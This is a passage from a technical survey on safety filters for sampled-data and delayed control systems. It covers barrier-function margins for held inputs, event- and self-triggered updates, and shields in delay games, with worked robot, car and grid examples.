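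h(next reading) ≥ (1 − γ)h(this reading) + δ.

Without δ, this is the standard barrier condition for discrete-time systems, which allows violations between readings. The margin δ prevents these violations by covering the greatest possible movement in one period, as the margin MT of Kaynama and colleagues does. It must satisfy δ ≥ HMT, where M is the state's greatest speed and H is the most that h can change per unit of movement. If h is at least δ at the end of a period, it was never below zero during that period.

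This method handles constraints of high relative degree without a chain of extra functions, because the acceleration affects the predicted position. It also handles constraints that involve the input directly. In one simulation, a robot on uneven ground had to avoid tipping over, which depends on the product of its commanded speed and turning rate. The filter can predict the motion by linearising it, integrating the equations numerically or running many simulations in parallel. Any prediction error has to be added to the margin. For the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a common way to integrate numerically, that error shrinks with the fifth power of T.

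The main margin still shrinks only in proportion to T. HMT is also the quantity that the first construction of Breeden and colleagues approaches as α gets steeper, so for an ordinary constraint, the zero-order method excludes more of the safe set than the curvature margin does when the period is short.

The definition also assumes that a safe input exists, and one of the paper's examples shows how strong this assumption is. An object must stay below position 10, its acceleration can be at most 10 in either direction, and the period T is 0.1 seconds. If the object is at position 10 and moving at speed 2, the condition requires a deceleration of at least 42, which exceeds the limit of 10. A barrier function based on position alone therefore does not meet the definition, because it does not account for the distance the object needs to stop. The simulation sets the margin δ to 0.01, but the object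 covers 0.2 in one period at its starting speed of 2, so the bound requires a margin of at least 0.2. The theorem therefore does not cover the simulated run, although the object stayed safe.

*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the zero-order condition to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics. Its margin may vary with time and state.

### Accepting a small violation

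Some engineers prefer to let the state leave the safe set slightly. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) call a family of controllers, one for each sampling period, practically safe if for every distance R > 0 there is a period T* such that, for every shorter period, the state at the sampling times stays within some set that contains the safe set and extends at most R beyond it. This definition does not limit how far the state can go between samples.

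Taylor and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the time between readings. The margins depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and cautious estimates can make the controller very conservative. Reducing that conservatism usually requires very fast sampling, which may be impractical and may excite vibrations or other behaviour that the model omits. They add that at high sampling rates, a violation between readings may be too small to matter or even to detect. This last argument is reasonable for a soft limit, such as a preferred distance from a wall, but harder to accept when h = 0 means a collision.

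Taylor and colleagues replace the exact motion over one sampling period, which engineers can rarely write down, with a Runge–Kutta approximation. The filter then applies a discrete-time barrier condition to the approximate next state. The error in one step shrinks faster than the period, so with fast enough sampling the pull back towards the safe set outweighs it. They simulated one-link and two-link pendulums for 10 seconds each, with sampling periods from 0.5 down to 0.01 seconds. Once the period was short enough, shortening it further reduced the worst distance outside the safe set. But the theorem gives no figure for that distance at a particular period, and the optimisation that chooses the torque includes no torque limit.

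Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, extend practical safety to all times. They treat the difference between the last reading and the current state as a disturbance. This difference is at most the sampling period times the state's maximum speed, so for any d > 0 a short enough period keeps h at or above −d. They then remove the violation by adding a term to the controller that pushes the input in the direction that raises h most. With this term, sampling fast enough keeps the system inside the original safe set, as long as the input has some minimum effect on h everywhere on the boundary.

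Bahati and colleagues simulated a car with adaptive cruise control approaching a slower one. When the car started on the boundary of the safe set, it broke the distance limit at every sampling frequency they tried unless the extra term was included. When it started inside the set, slow sampling still led to violations. They acknowledge that their formula for a safe sampling period is conservative and uses constants that are hard to find, so they also propose a trigger to choose the sampling times.

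An explicit figure for the violation is more useful to a designer than a promise that it will eventually become small. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, derive one for filters that keep the frequency and voltage of an electricity grid within limits. Suppose a held command satisfies the barrier condition at each reading, and let L be the greatest rate at which ḣ + α(h) can change in between. If α(h) = γh, where γ is now a rate per second, and the system starts inside the safe set, then at all times

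h ≥ −LT/γ.

For a constraint of higher relative degree, the product of the rates in the chain replaces γ. The theorem requires the system to stay in the region where the model is valid. Albustami and colleagues check this separately by computing all the states the system could reach.

For the robot and the wall, L is 3 × 30 = 90 centimetres per second squared, so the formula gives an upper bound of 15 centimetres on how far the robot can pass the wall's position. The true worst case is 5 centimetres, when the robot takes a reading 10 centimetres from the wall. An engineer who cannot accept any violation can apply the same filter to an imaginary wall 15 centimetres in front of the real one. The speed limit is then 3(d − 15) = 3d − 45, the same limit that the first margin produced.

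## Choosing update times by events or by prediction

With a fixed sampling period, a controller computes new inputs just as often far from danger as close to it. An event-triggered controller instead holds its input while the barrier condition has slack, and computes a new input when the slack is nearly used up. The slack is the amount by which the held input u exceeds the requirement:

slack = ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)).

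In self-triggered control, the controller works out at each update how long the new input will stay safe, and waits until then.

The robot with the speed limit of 3d, where d is its distance from the wall, shows how many updates can be saved. If it is 60 centimetres away and drives at 12 centimetres per second, it stays within the limit until it is 4 centimetres away, which takes 4.7 seconds. A controller with a half-second period would compute nine new inputs in that time.

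### A trigger based on the barrier function

Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, base the trigger on how far the state has moved since the last update at time tᵢ:

e(t) = x(tᵢ) − x(t).

The controller chose its input for x(tᵢ), so the input suits the current state less well as e grows. They assume that the harm has a limit:

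ḣ ≥ −α(h(x)) − ι(‖e‖),

where ι is an increasing function with ι(0) = 0. An obvious trigger is then to update when

ι(‖e‖) = σα(h(x)),

for some positive constant σ. Until that moment ḣ is at least −(1 + σ)α(h), which is still a barrier condition, so the system cannot leave the safe set. Far inside the set α(h) is large, and the state may move a long way before the next update.

This trigger copies a standard one for stability, which means bringing a system to rest at a chosen point. In the standard trigger, the permitted error is proportional to the system's distance from that point.

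### Updates without limit near the boundary

As a system approaches its resting point, the permitted error shrinks, but the system also slows down, so the actual error grows more slowly and the time between updates can stay the same. The robot behaves like this if, at each update, it sets its speed to 1.5 times its distance from the wall, which is half the permitted speed. It then satisfies the condition until the distance has halved, which takes a third of a second from any starting distance.

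Near the boundary of a safe set, however, a system may keep moving at full speed along the boundary. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a point that circles the origin and must stay within a circle of radius 1:

x₁′ = x₂ + x₁u, x₂′ = −x₁ + x₂u, h = 1 − ‖x‖².

The controller sets u = h/2, which pushes the point outwards more and more weakly as it nears the circle. The point never crosses the circle, but it keeps moving at a speed of about 1. The error therefore grows at a steady rate while the permitted error shrinks towards zero with h.

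With σ = ½, the time between updates is about h/4. When h is 0.1, the controller has to update about 40 times per unit of time. Ten units later, the rate has risen to about 800,000. The number of updates in any finite time is still finite, so this is not Zeno behaviour. In theory the point stays safe forever, but the required rate eventually exceeds what any computer can manage.

### What guarantees a minimum interval

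Taylor and colleagues remove the problem by requiring a stronger condition, with a constant d > 0:

ḣ ≥ −α(h(x)) + d − ι(‖e‖).

With a fresh input, the system now moves inwards at the boundary, and h rises at a rate of at least d. The trigger can therefore tolerate some error even there. In its simplest form, the controller updates when ι(‖e‖) = σd, with σ at most 1. If the state moves at a speed of at most F, and ι grows by at most L per unit of error, the time between updates is at least

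τ = σd/(LF).

For controllers that provide no such inward push, Taylor and colleagues replace h with h + b, which moves the boundary outwards. At the new boundary h is −b, so the original condition already forces the system back at a rate of −α(−b), and this rate serves as d. A larger b gives a longer minimum interval. For the circling point, b = 0.02 allows the radius to exceed 1 by one per cent and guarantees about 0.009 units of time between updates. If this violation is unacceptable, the engineer can start from a slightly smaller safe set, which keeps the minimum interval but excludes a strip of safe states. In simulation, both triggers kept the point inside the original circle, but the intervals approached zero with the first trigger and stayed above the bound with the second.

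The enlargement works only if the controller can drive the system back from outside the original set. The braking car has no command that makes h rise, so the theorem does not guarantee a minimum interval between updates, even though the car can hold full braking until it stops, with no updates.

Bahati and colleagues avoid the enlargement because the extra term in their controller, which pushes h upwards, replaces d. They also trigger on the slack itself, in a slightly relaxed barrier condition, rather than on a bound for the effect of e. They prove that the time between updates is never shorter than a certain fixed period, which would also be safe. That period is conservative, so the trigger usually waits longer. In their cruise-control simulation, the car stayed inside the safe set. The engineer can run the trigger without knowing the constants in the formula for the fixed period, but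 needs them to work out from the proof how fast the computer has to be.

### Predicting the next update

Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, calculate the next update time in advance. Suppose the state is xₖ, the new input is uₖ, and the velocity f changes by at most L per unit of distance moved. After a time t, the state has moved by at most

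(‖f(xₖ, uₖ)‖/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The computer uses this distance to find a lower bound on the slack. The time at which the bound reaches zero is the safe period. This calculation does not require a solution of the equations of motion, but the bound grows exponentially, so it becomes very cautious over long periods. A similar calculation gives the time for which the input still brings the system closer to its target, and the controller updates at the earlier of the two times.

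Yang and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator that had to stay between positions −10 and 10. It started at position 6, moving at speed 5 away from its target at −7. The controller updated more often as the object approached the limit at −10, and the interval settled at 0.3166 seconds near the target. The object stayed within its limits, whereas a periodic controller that updated every 0.75 seconds let it pass −10 between the third and fourth second. This comparison shows that 0.75 seconds is too long, but it doesn't show that self-triggering saves updates, because Yang and colleagues do not count the updates and their controller updates more than twice as often as the periodic one near the target.

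The method can also predict a safe period of zero. When the agent's proposal is unsafe, the filter often picks an input that only just satisfies the barrier condition, which leaves no slack at the moment of the update. Yang and colleagues prove that the interval stays positive near the target, but, as Taylor and colleagues point out, that proof concerns stability, not safety. To keep the safe period above zero, the filter would have to choose only inputs that leave some slack, as the fixed-period margins do.

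### Partly unknown dynamics

A prediction is only as good as the model behind it. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2021), in *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, give the controller an approximate model that runs alongside the real system and receives the same inputs. The controller updates when any of three events occurs:

- The difference between the measured state and the model's state reaches a fixed bound.
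- The rate of change of this difference reaches a fixed bound. (For constraints of higher relative degree, the higher derivatives have bounds too.)
- The model's state reaches the edge of a box around its value at the last update.

At each update, the filter chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition for every state in the box and every error within the bounds, so the input stays safe until one of the events occurs. The controller then resets the model to the measured state and corrects its equations. A larger box means fewer updates, but the filter rules out more inputs because the condition must hold for more states.

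In a 30-second simulation of cruise control, a car started 100 metres behind a slower one, and random disturbances acted on its motion. A periodic controller computed 300 inputs, one every 0.1 seconds, and broke the distance limit. The event-triggered controller computed about half as many and kept to the limit. Doubling the disturbances in acceleration and relative speed increased the number of updates by about 23 per cent.

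The safety comparison is uneven because the periodic controller used the ordinary barrier condition with no margin for held inputs. The saving in computation is also smaller than the saving in updates, since each event-triggered update requires solving several extra optimisation problems to find the worst cases in the box. At the start, the cars approach each other at about 6 metres per second and the box extends 0.5 metres in each direction, so the model reaches the edge of the box in about 0.08 seconds. The event-triggered controller therefore updates more often than the periodic one at first and saves updates only later.

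Recent work combines boxes with prediction. *Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) predicts h with a Taylor expansion, much as the curvature margin does, and computes a new input when the state leaves a box. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit, so the controller also updates when the time runs out. At each update, the controller chooses the longest limit from a short list for which a permitted input exists. In the paper's cruise-control simulation, this method needed fewer updates than a version with one fixed limit and less often reached a point where no input was permitted.

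### The monitor samples too

An event trigger reduces the number of updates only if something else monitors the state between them. The proofs for event triggers assume perfect detection, as do the event-triggered models in differential dynamic logic, but no digital monitor achieves it. In the simulation by Xiao and colleagues, for example, the sensor took 20 readings a second, so an event could go unnoticed for up to 50 milliseconds.

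The realistic version is periodic event-triggered control, in which the controller checks the trigger at regular times and computes a new input only if the check requires it. To be sound, the trigger has to fire early. Let p be the time between checks, and let a be the fastest rate at which the slack can fall while the input stays the same. The controller then has to update whenever a check finds

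slack < ap.

Every new input also needs a slack of at least ap, or it might become unsafe before the next check.

This is the fixed-period margin with the time between checks replacing the time between updates. The robot's slack can fall by 90 centimetres per second every second. If the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, the margin is 0.9 centimetres per second, and the robot can come within 0.3 centimetres of the wall. With a half-second period, it could come only within 15 centimetres. A controller that computed a new input at every check would need the same margin as the monitor. Event triggering therefore reduces computation, communication and wear on actuators, but it does not make the shield more permissive than ordinary sampling at the monitor's rate.

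The saving can still be large when a check takes much less computation than an update. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a spacecraft approaching a target for 120 seconds. The filter allows 50 milliseconds to compute each input, and the old input has to stay safe until the new one is ready. The trigger uses two counters modelled on nerve cells. One fills when the slack is low, and the other fills when the held input differs too much from the one the ordinary controller would choose. Both leak slowly, and the computer starts computing a new input when either is full.

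The computer checked the counters every 2.5 milliseconds, or 48,000 times, but solved the filter's optimisation problem only 142 times. A periodic filter with the same margin solved it 2,401 times. Ogri and colleagues confirmed that the trigger fires early enough to allow for the fall in slack between two checks. Only 4 of the 142 updates came from the safety counter. The other 138 kept the spacecraft's flight close to what the ordinary controller commanded, so the number of updates depended mostly on how much deviation the designers tolerated.

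The lowest value of h was 0.00001, but this was also its value at the start, so the experiment is a weak test of how closely the filter lets the spacecraft approach the boundary. Updates were 0.85 seconds apart on average, but with the simulation's settings the proof guarantees only that they are at least about 0.057 seconds apart, barely more than the periodic filter's 0.05. An engineer who relies on the proof has to reserve almost as much computing power as the periodic filter needs, although other tasks can usually use most of it.

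### An adversary that moves suddenly

Self-triggered control needs no monitor between updates, but its prediction has to cover everything an adversary might do in that time. For example, the robot might face a trolley instead of a wall, and the trolley can roll towards it at up to 20 centimetres per second. The robot is again 60 centimetres away and drives at 12 centimetres per second. A controller that assumes the trolley will stand still predicts a safe period of 4.7 seconds, but if the trolley starts to roll at full speed just after the update, the two collide after 1.9 seconds.

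A sound controller includes the trolley's top speed in the barrier condition, which becomes v + 20 ≤ 3d for a robot at speed v and distance d. The robot satisfies this condition until the gap is 10.7 centimetres. A self-triggered controller has to allow for the trolley already rolling, so it updates after 1.5 seconds even if the trolley never moves. An event-triggered controller measures the gap, so it can hold its input for 4.1 seconds if the trolley stands still, and it updates sooner if the trolley rolls. Yang and colleagues left disturbances to future work, so their safe periods do not account for them.

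An event trigger also has to use the trolley's top speed, not its measured speed. Otherwise the slack would drop by 20 centimetres per second the instant the trolley started, and no monitor could catch this in advance, however often it checked. Ogri and colleagues include the largest possible disturbance in their slack. The triggers of Xiao and colleagues are more vulnerable to sudden jumps, because their proof requires the controller to detect each error as it reaches its bound. In the cruise-control simulation, the disturbance to the relative speed could be up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while the bound on the corresponding error was 0.5. If the disturbance jumps, the error can pass its bound before the controller can respond.

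### Learned controllers and shields

A trigger based on e is awkward for a learned agent because the function ι depends on how sharply the controller's output changes with the state, and a neural network's output can change very sharply. *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling* (2025) proves a minimum interval for learned controllers that depends on a bound on this sharpness. However, the proof is for stability, and as the circling point shows, such results do not automatically carry over to safety. A shield can instead monitor the slack of the held action, which depends on the plant and the action but not on how the agent chose it. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) uses prediction for a controller that learns while it runs, computing a safe period from the last sampled state.

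During training, the amount of computation the shield needs matters most, because the agent often practises in many simulated environments at once. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation with an idea from periodic event-triggered control. The filter computes a new input at every sample, using a formula that is valid as long as the same safety constraints limit the input. It searches for a new set of limiting constraints only when a quick check shows that the set has changed. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, it searched 8 times in 3,000 samples. Mestres and colleagues also applied the filter to reinforcement learning. Because the filter doesn't hold inputs any longer than usual, it needs no extra margin for the trigger, but they note that it still needs the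 ordinary margin for held inputs.

Events can also switch a whole filter on and off. *Intermittent Safety Filters for Event-Triggered Safety Maneuvers with Application to Satellite Orbit Transfers* (2023) describes a filter that starts when an event signals danger, steers the satellite to states with a higher h, and then switches off, leaving the ordinary controller to continue alone. *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a similar switch for the constraint that keeps two cooperating robot arms apart. The constraint switches on at an alert distance and off only at a slightly larger one, which prevents rapid switching. If a digital monitor checks the distance, the alert distance has to exceed the minimum distance by at least as much as the arms can close between two checks.

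## Shields under latency and delayed observation

Most of the proofs so far assume that a new command takes effect the instant the controller takes a reading. With latency, the shield has to approve a command for a state the machine has not reached yet, while earlier commands are still on their way to the actuators. A shorter sampling period does not solve this problem, because a controller that takes a reading every 10 milliseconds may still need 200 milliseconds to recognise an obstacle in a camera image. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, also list noise filters, slow motors and network transmission among the causes of delay.

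### The car with a command on its way

A car drives towards an obstacle at 20 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², and it reads its state every 0.5 seconds. If each command takes effect 0.2 seconds after its reading, the car spends those 0.2 seconds following the previous command, which the shield can no longer change. The new command then stays in force until 0.7 seconds after the reading.

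If the pending command is to accelerate and the shield permits acceleration again, the car accelerates for the full 0.7 seconds. It covers 14.49 metres, reaches 21.4 m/s and needs another 45.80 metres to stop, or 60.29 metres in total. If the pending command is to brake, the car first slows to 19 m/s over 3.90 metres. It then accelerates back to 20 m/s over 9.75 metres and needs 40 metres to stop, so 53.65 metres are enough.

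| Pending command | Distance needed to stop in time | Distance needed to permit acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 45.66 m | 60.29 m |
| Coast | 44.00 m | 58.35 m |
| Brake | 40.00 m | 53.65 m |

Without latency, the two distances were 40 and 54.35 metres. The last figure in the table is slightly lower than 54.35 because the car is certain to brake for the first 0.2 seconds. A shield that ignored the latency and permitted acceleration at 54.35 metres while another acceleration was pending would let the car hit the obstacle at 7.7 m/s.

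Sampling alone made some of the car's safe actions unsafe but none of its safe states, whereas latency can make states unsafe too. At 43 metres from the obstacle, the car can still stop if the pending command is to brake, but no controller can stop it in time if the pending command is to accelerate. Safety therefore depends on the pending command as well as on speed and distance, so the winning region must consist of pairs of states and pending commands.

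A shield that does not store its last command must assume the worst one and always require 60.29 metres. If the car is 55 metres away and about to brake, this shield forbids an acceleration that would be safe. Storing that one command removes this unnecessary conservatism.

### Adding one step of delay at a time

The car's motion during the latency is predictable, but an adversary can make moves during that time that the shield has not yet observed. *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in finite safety games. With a delay of δ steps, the controller chooses an action for the current state, but the latest state it has observed is δ steps old. It has a record of the actions it has sent since then, but not of the environment's moves.

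The effect of delay on a shield depends only on the sum of the sensing and actuation delays. If readings arrive n steps late and commands take m steps to act, the state at one moment influences the machine n + m steps later than it would without delay. Any other split with the same sum produces the same machine behavior, so a designer can treat a slow camera and a slow actuator alike.

Chen and colleagues use a small game to show why the controller needs memory. Actions a and b are both safe in state c₁, but only a is safe in c₂ and only b is safe in c₃. Suppose the controller has just observed c₁, and its next action will take effect one turn later. By then the system will be in c₂ or c₃, depending on the action that is still pending. Unless the controller has stored that pending action, it can't determine whether to send a or b next.

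The direct solution treats the list of pending actions as part of the state and solves the larger game as if there were no delay. With |A| possible actions and a delay of δ steps, this multiplies the number of states by |A|^δ. For a delay of three steps, the factor is 27 with three actions and 15,625 with 25.

Chen and colleagues avoid building the whole game at once. Their algorithm first computes the most permissive strategy without delay, P₀(s) = P(s), and then adds one step of delay at a time. Let a₁ be the oldest pending action, and let N(s, a₁) again be the set of states that may follow s under a₁. Then

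P_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = the intersection of P_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d) over all s′ in N(s, a₁).

A new action must therefore be safe, with one step less delay, in every state the environment could have chosen in the meantime. If no action meets this condition, the algorithm marks that combination of state and pending actions as lost. It then removes every earlier action that could lead there, which may cause further combinations to be lost.

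The algorithm discards lost states before it moves on to the next delay, because a state that is lost at one delay is also lost at every longer delay. If a controller could win from that state with a longer delay, it could also win with the shorter one by waiting before it applies each action.

The result is the most permissive strategy for the given delay. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proves that a shield built from this strategy interferes with an agent only where every correct shield with the same information must also interfere. The additional restrictions are therefore unavoidable within the finite game, and any conservatism comes from how the game represents the real system.

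The states unavoidably lost to delay can include some from which the environment cannot guarantee a win either. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the environment calls heads or tails, and the controller has to repeat the call. The controller can copy the call if there is no delay, but with any delay it has to guess, so no strategy guarantees success. The environment cannot guarantee that the controller fails, because it cannot see the pending guess. A shield still has to exclude such states, because the controller cannot guarantee safety from them.

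### Memory and computing time

In the worst case, the algorithm still takes time that grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba gives a bound proportional to

δ · |S| · e · |A|^δ,

where |S| is the number of states in which the agent moves, and e is the largest number of moves the environment has in any state.

The step-by-step algorithm can be much faster in practice. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a game in which a robot has to avoid a child in a room of 7 by 7 squares. With a delay of one turn, which they count as two moves because the robot and the child each move once, the direct solution took 2,183 seconds and the step-by-step algorithm took 19. With a delay of three moves, the direct solution did not finish within an hour, while the step-by-step algorithm took 52 seconds to show that the robot could no longer win.

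Both programs used the same simple solver. The comparison with SafetySynth, a competition-winning solver, is less one-sided. In a version of the game where the child only moves left or down, SafetySynth was faster in the largest room at short delays, but at a delay of five moves it took 2,225 seconds, while the step-by-step algorithm took 33 seconds.

An engineer can also use the algorithm to find the longest delay a system tolerates, by increasing the delay step by step until the controller can no longer win from the starting state. This may take a long time. Chen and colleagues point to games that the controller loses only when the delay is exponential in the size of the game. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) studies how hard games with delay are to solve by comparing them with an older type of game, in which the delay lets one player see some of the other's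 moves in advance.

Cano Córdoba extends the algorithm to shields that store only the last μ of their δ pending actions. This reduces the factor |A|^δ to |A|^μ, but a state can be safe only if the system needs at least δ − μ + 1 steps to leave the delay-free winning region. With no memory, the shield must keep the system far enough inside this region that no sequence of moves during the delay could take it out.

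### Choosing a replacement action

A post-posed shield has to replace an unsafe action with one from P_δ. Every member of that set is safe, so the choice affects only how often the shield will have to intervene later. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two rules, each of which gives every state a score:

- Controllability is the longest delay at which the controller can still win from the state, up to a chosen limit.
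- Robustness is the length of the shortest path from the state to an unsafe one.

The shield has no observation of the current state, so it averages the score over the states the system may have reached and picks the action with the highest average. The average weights every possible sequence of moves equally. A more realistic model of the environment could improve the choice, and even a poor model cannot make the shield unsafe.

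Robustness is easier to compute because it needs only one search through the game, while controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to the limit. Cano Córdoba proves that the two scores can differ by any amount. For example, if the environment never has more than one possible move, a controller with enough memory can always work out the current state. It can therefore tolerate any delay, even when the system is one step from an unsafe state. In experiments, however, choosing actions by either score usually led to the same action.

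### What delay cost in two simulations

Cano Córdoba and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test shields that use the robustness rule. They modified the simulator's standard driver to be more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield received the other car's position and speed late. The game recorded each car's distance to the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, giving about 1.1 million combinations. Each turn lasted 0.5 seconds, and each car could accelerate, coast or brake.

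Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without delay and 13, 48 and 167 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. Each step of delay after the first multiplied the time by about 3.6, close to the factor of three that comes from the number of actions. The longest delay corresponds to 1.5 seconds of driving, so the method can handle realistic delays in a game of this size. With more actions to choose from, each further step of delay would increase the computation time much more.

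With longer delays, the shield made the car brake earlier and intervened for longer. It also switched on and off several times in one run, because it prepared for worst-case behaviour from the other car that often did not happen. In a second scenario, a pedestrian could move 1 metre per step. After a delay of three steps, the pedestrian might be 3 metres closer than the shield had last observed, so the shield again made the car brake earlier. The cars avoided a collision in all the tested scenarios.

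The second experiment measured the effect on an agent's performance. A robot collected treasures in a grid with four dead ends while a child, moving partly at random, chased it. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The thesis adds the results for a preemptive shield, which lets the robot choose from the list of safe actions.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
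| Score, robustness rule | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score, controllability rule | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Score, preemptive shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions, robustness rule | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, controllability rule | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Interventions, preemptive shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

With the robustness rule, three steps of delay reduced the score by 37 per cent and increased the number of interventions by 34 per cent. The first step caused more than half of the drop in score. The robot moves on a grid, so the game models its world exactly and the shield forbids nothing that it could safely allow. The drop in score is harder to interpret, because a robot that planned for the delay might have lost less. The preemptive shield allowed higher scores at every delay but intervened more often, perhaps because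 the robot's own choices, unlike the replacement rules, did not move it away from danger.

### A shield with no permitted action

In the driving experiments, the shield sometimes reached a state where it could not permit any action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretisation errors and report that no safety violation followed.

This cannot happen in the game itself, because a winning strategy always has a next action and the algorithm removes every path that leads to an empty set. An empty set during a run therefore shows that the simulated car made a move that the game did not include. A grid this coarse can easily omit such moves. A car at 5 m/s covers 2.5 metres in one turn, but the game stores distances in multiples of 2 metres and gives only one next state for each combination of actions, so it has to round.

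Once the real system departs from the model, the proof no longer applies, and the thesis acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is then undefined. The cars may have stayed safe because the designers had overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power, which left some room for error. Their safety is encouraging evidence about the tested scenarios, but it comes only from testing. Cano Córdoba suggests that a finer grid would make the errors negligible. To restore the guarantee, the game would also have to list every cell that the car might reach, and the shield would need a fallback for states outside the model.

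The car game can also miss collisions for a reason unrelated to delay. It counts a collision only if both cars are equally far from the crossing at the end of a turn. If one car starts a turn further away than the other and ends it closer, their distances must have been equal in between, but the game does not count this as a collision.

### Predicting the state at the moment of action

For barrier functions, the computer can predict the effect of the pending commands while the machine runs. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, assume that the latency equals n sampling periods. The controller stores its last n commands and repeats three steps:

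1. It simulates the machine from the current reading, under the stored commands, to predict the state x̂ in which the next command will take effect.
2. It chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition at x̂, including the margin for held inputs.
3. It adds this command to the store and drops the oldest one.

The barrier condition keeps its form, so the filter can still find the closest permitted command with a quadratic program. The simulation is the only extra work. Singletary and colleagues point out that the method depends on sampling. Each input stays constant for a whole period, so a finite list describes all the inputs that have yet to take effect, whereas a continuous-time controller would need a complete record of its recent inputs.

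This procedure gives the same distances for the car as before. If an acceleration is pending, the predicted speed is 20.4 m/s and the predicted distance is 4.04 metres shorter. The braking rule for a half-second period requires 56.25 metres at that speed, and adding the 4.04 metres gives 60.29 metres. The calculation is the same even though the latency here is less than one period.

If the model is exact and the system stays inside the safe set until the first command takes effect, it never leaves the set. If the model is not exact, the filter has to satisfy the barrier condition for every state within the largest possible prediction error of x̂. For example, if a gust of wind could change the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² during the 0.2 seconds of latency, the predicted speed could be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s and the predicted position by up to 1 centimetre. The required distance would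 then grow by 0.49 metres, almost entirely because of the error in speed.

A small error may grow over a longer delay. Singletary and colleagues avoid this for systems in which two runs with the same inputs never drift apart. Their example, a Segway that has to balance, lacks this property, so they add a feedback term to the controller. But their stability proof assumes this term acts immediately, so the proof does not apply if the same latency also delays the feedback.

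In simulation, the Segway had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. The ordinary barrier condition kept it there at 40 readings per second, but failed at 20 readings per second and also with an input delay of 30 milliseconds. Adding a margin to the condition kept the Segway within the limit. If no command satisfies this stricter condition, the filter can use a backup controller that steers the Segway to a small set of states known to be safe. The barrier function describes the states from which this backup works, so the filter does not need to find a permitted command every time.

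In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) examine whether a permitted command exists. They combine prediction with a controller that is itself a dynamic system, and derive a formula for when this controller can keep both the state and the input within their limits. An adjustable margin covers prediction errors, including those from an uncertain delay. Their example is adaptive cruise control with slow actuators. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) deals with delays that the model leaves out. Its barrier condition applies only at the time steps, so a continuous machine would still need a margin for the motion between them.

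### Variable delays and lost messages

Jitter in the sampling period can shrink the winning region even if readings never come late, but variable latency need not. Chen and colleagues prove that a controller can win with delays of up to δ steps, even when messages arrive out of order, if and only if it can win with a constant delay of δ. If every message carries a time stamp, the receiver can store an early message and use it when the full delay has passed.

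In the car example, storing commands this way reduces the distance the shield must require. Suppose the latency may be anything from 0 to 0.2 seconds, the pending command is to brake, and the shield is checking a command to accelerate. If the actuators apply commands on arrival, the acceleration may start immediately and last until the next command arrives, up to 0.7 seconds later. The shield must then require a distance of 60.29 metres. If the actuators hold every command until 0.2 seconds after the reading it is based on, 53.65 metres is enough.

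Messages may also get lost. Suppose up to k in a row can be lost and the rest arrive without delay, so the controller always has a reading at most k turns old. Chen and colleagues show that it can then win exactly when it can win with a constant delay of k turns. After each reading, it computes an action for the present turn and one for each of the next k turns, and uses the later ones only if no new reading arrives. If commands may get lost, the controller sends the whole list every time and the actuators store it.

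The set of winnable states therefore depends on the longest delay, but the permitted actions do not have to. When a fresh reading arrives, the controller can use the strategy for a short delay, which permits more actions, as long as it stays within states that are safe for the longest delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not use this freedom in their shields, which always assume the longest delay.

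These results apply to games that proceed in equal steps. Larsen and Zimmermann study timed games, in which events can happen at any moment and each command takes effect a fixed time after the controller sends it. In their example, a box on a conveyor belt passes a drill and a paint station before it reaches a piston, which must push it off the belt. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each place, and the controller has two commands for the piston, one that takes effect after 13 seconds and one after 22. The box is certain to be in front of the piston from 20 to 24 seconds after it arrives at the drill, so the controller can send the 22-second command on its arrival there. If the box may spend 6 to 10 seconds at each place, no strategy is certain to succeed, because the uncertainty about the box's position adds up while the command is pending.

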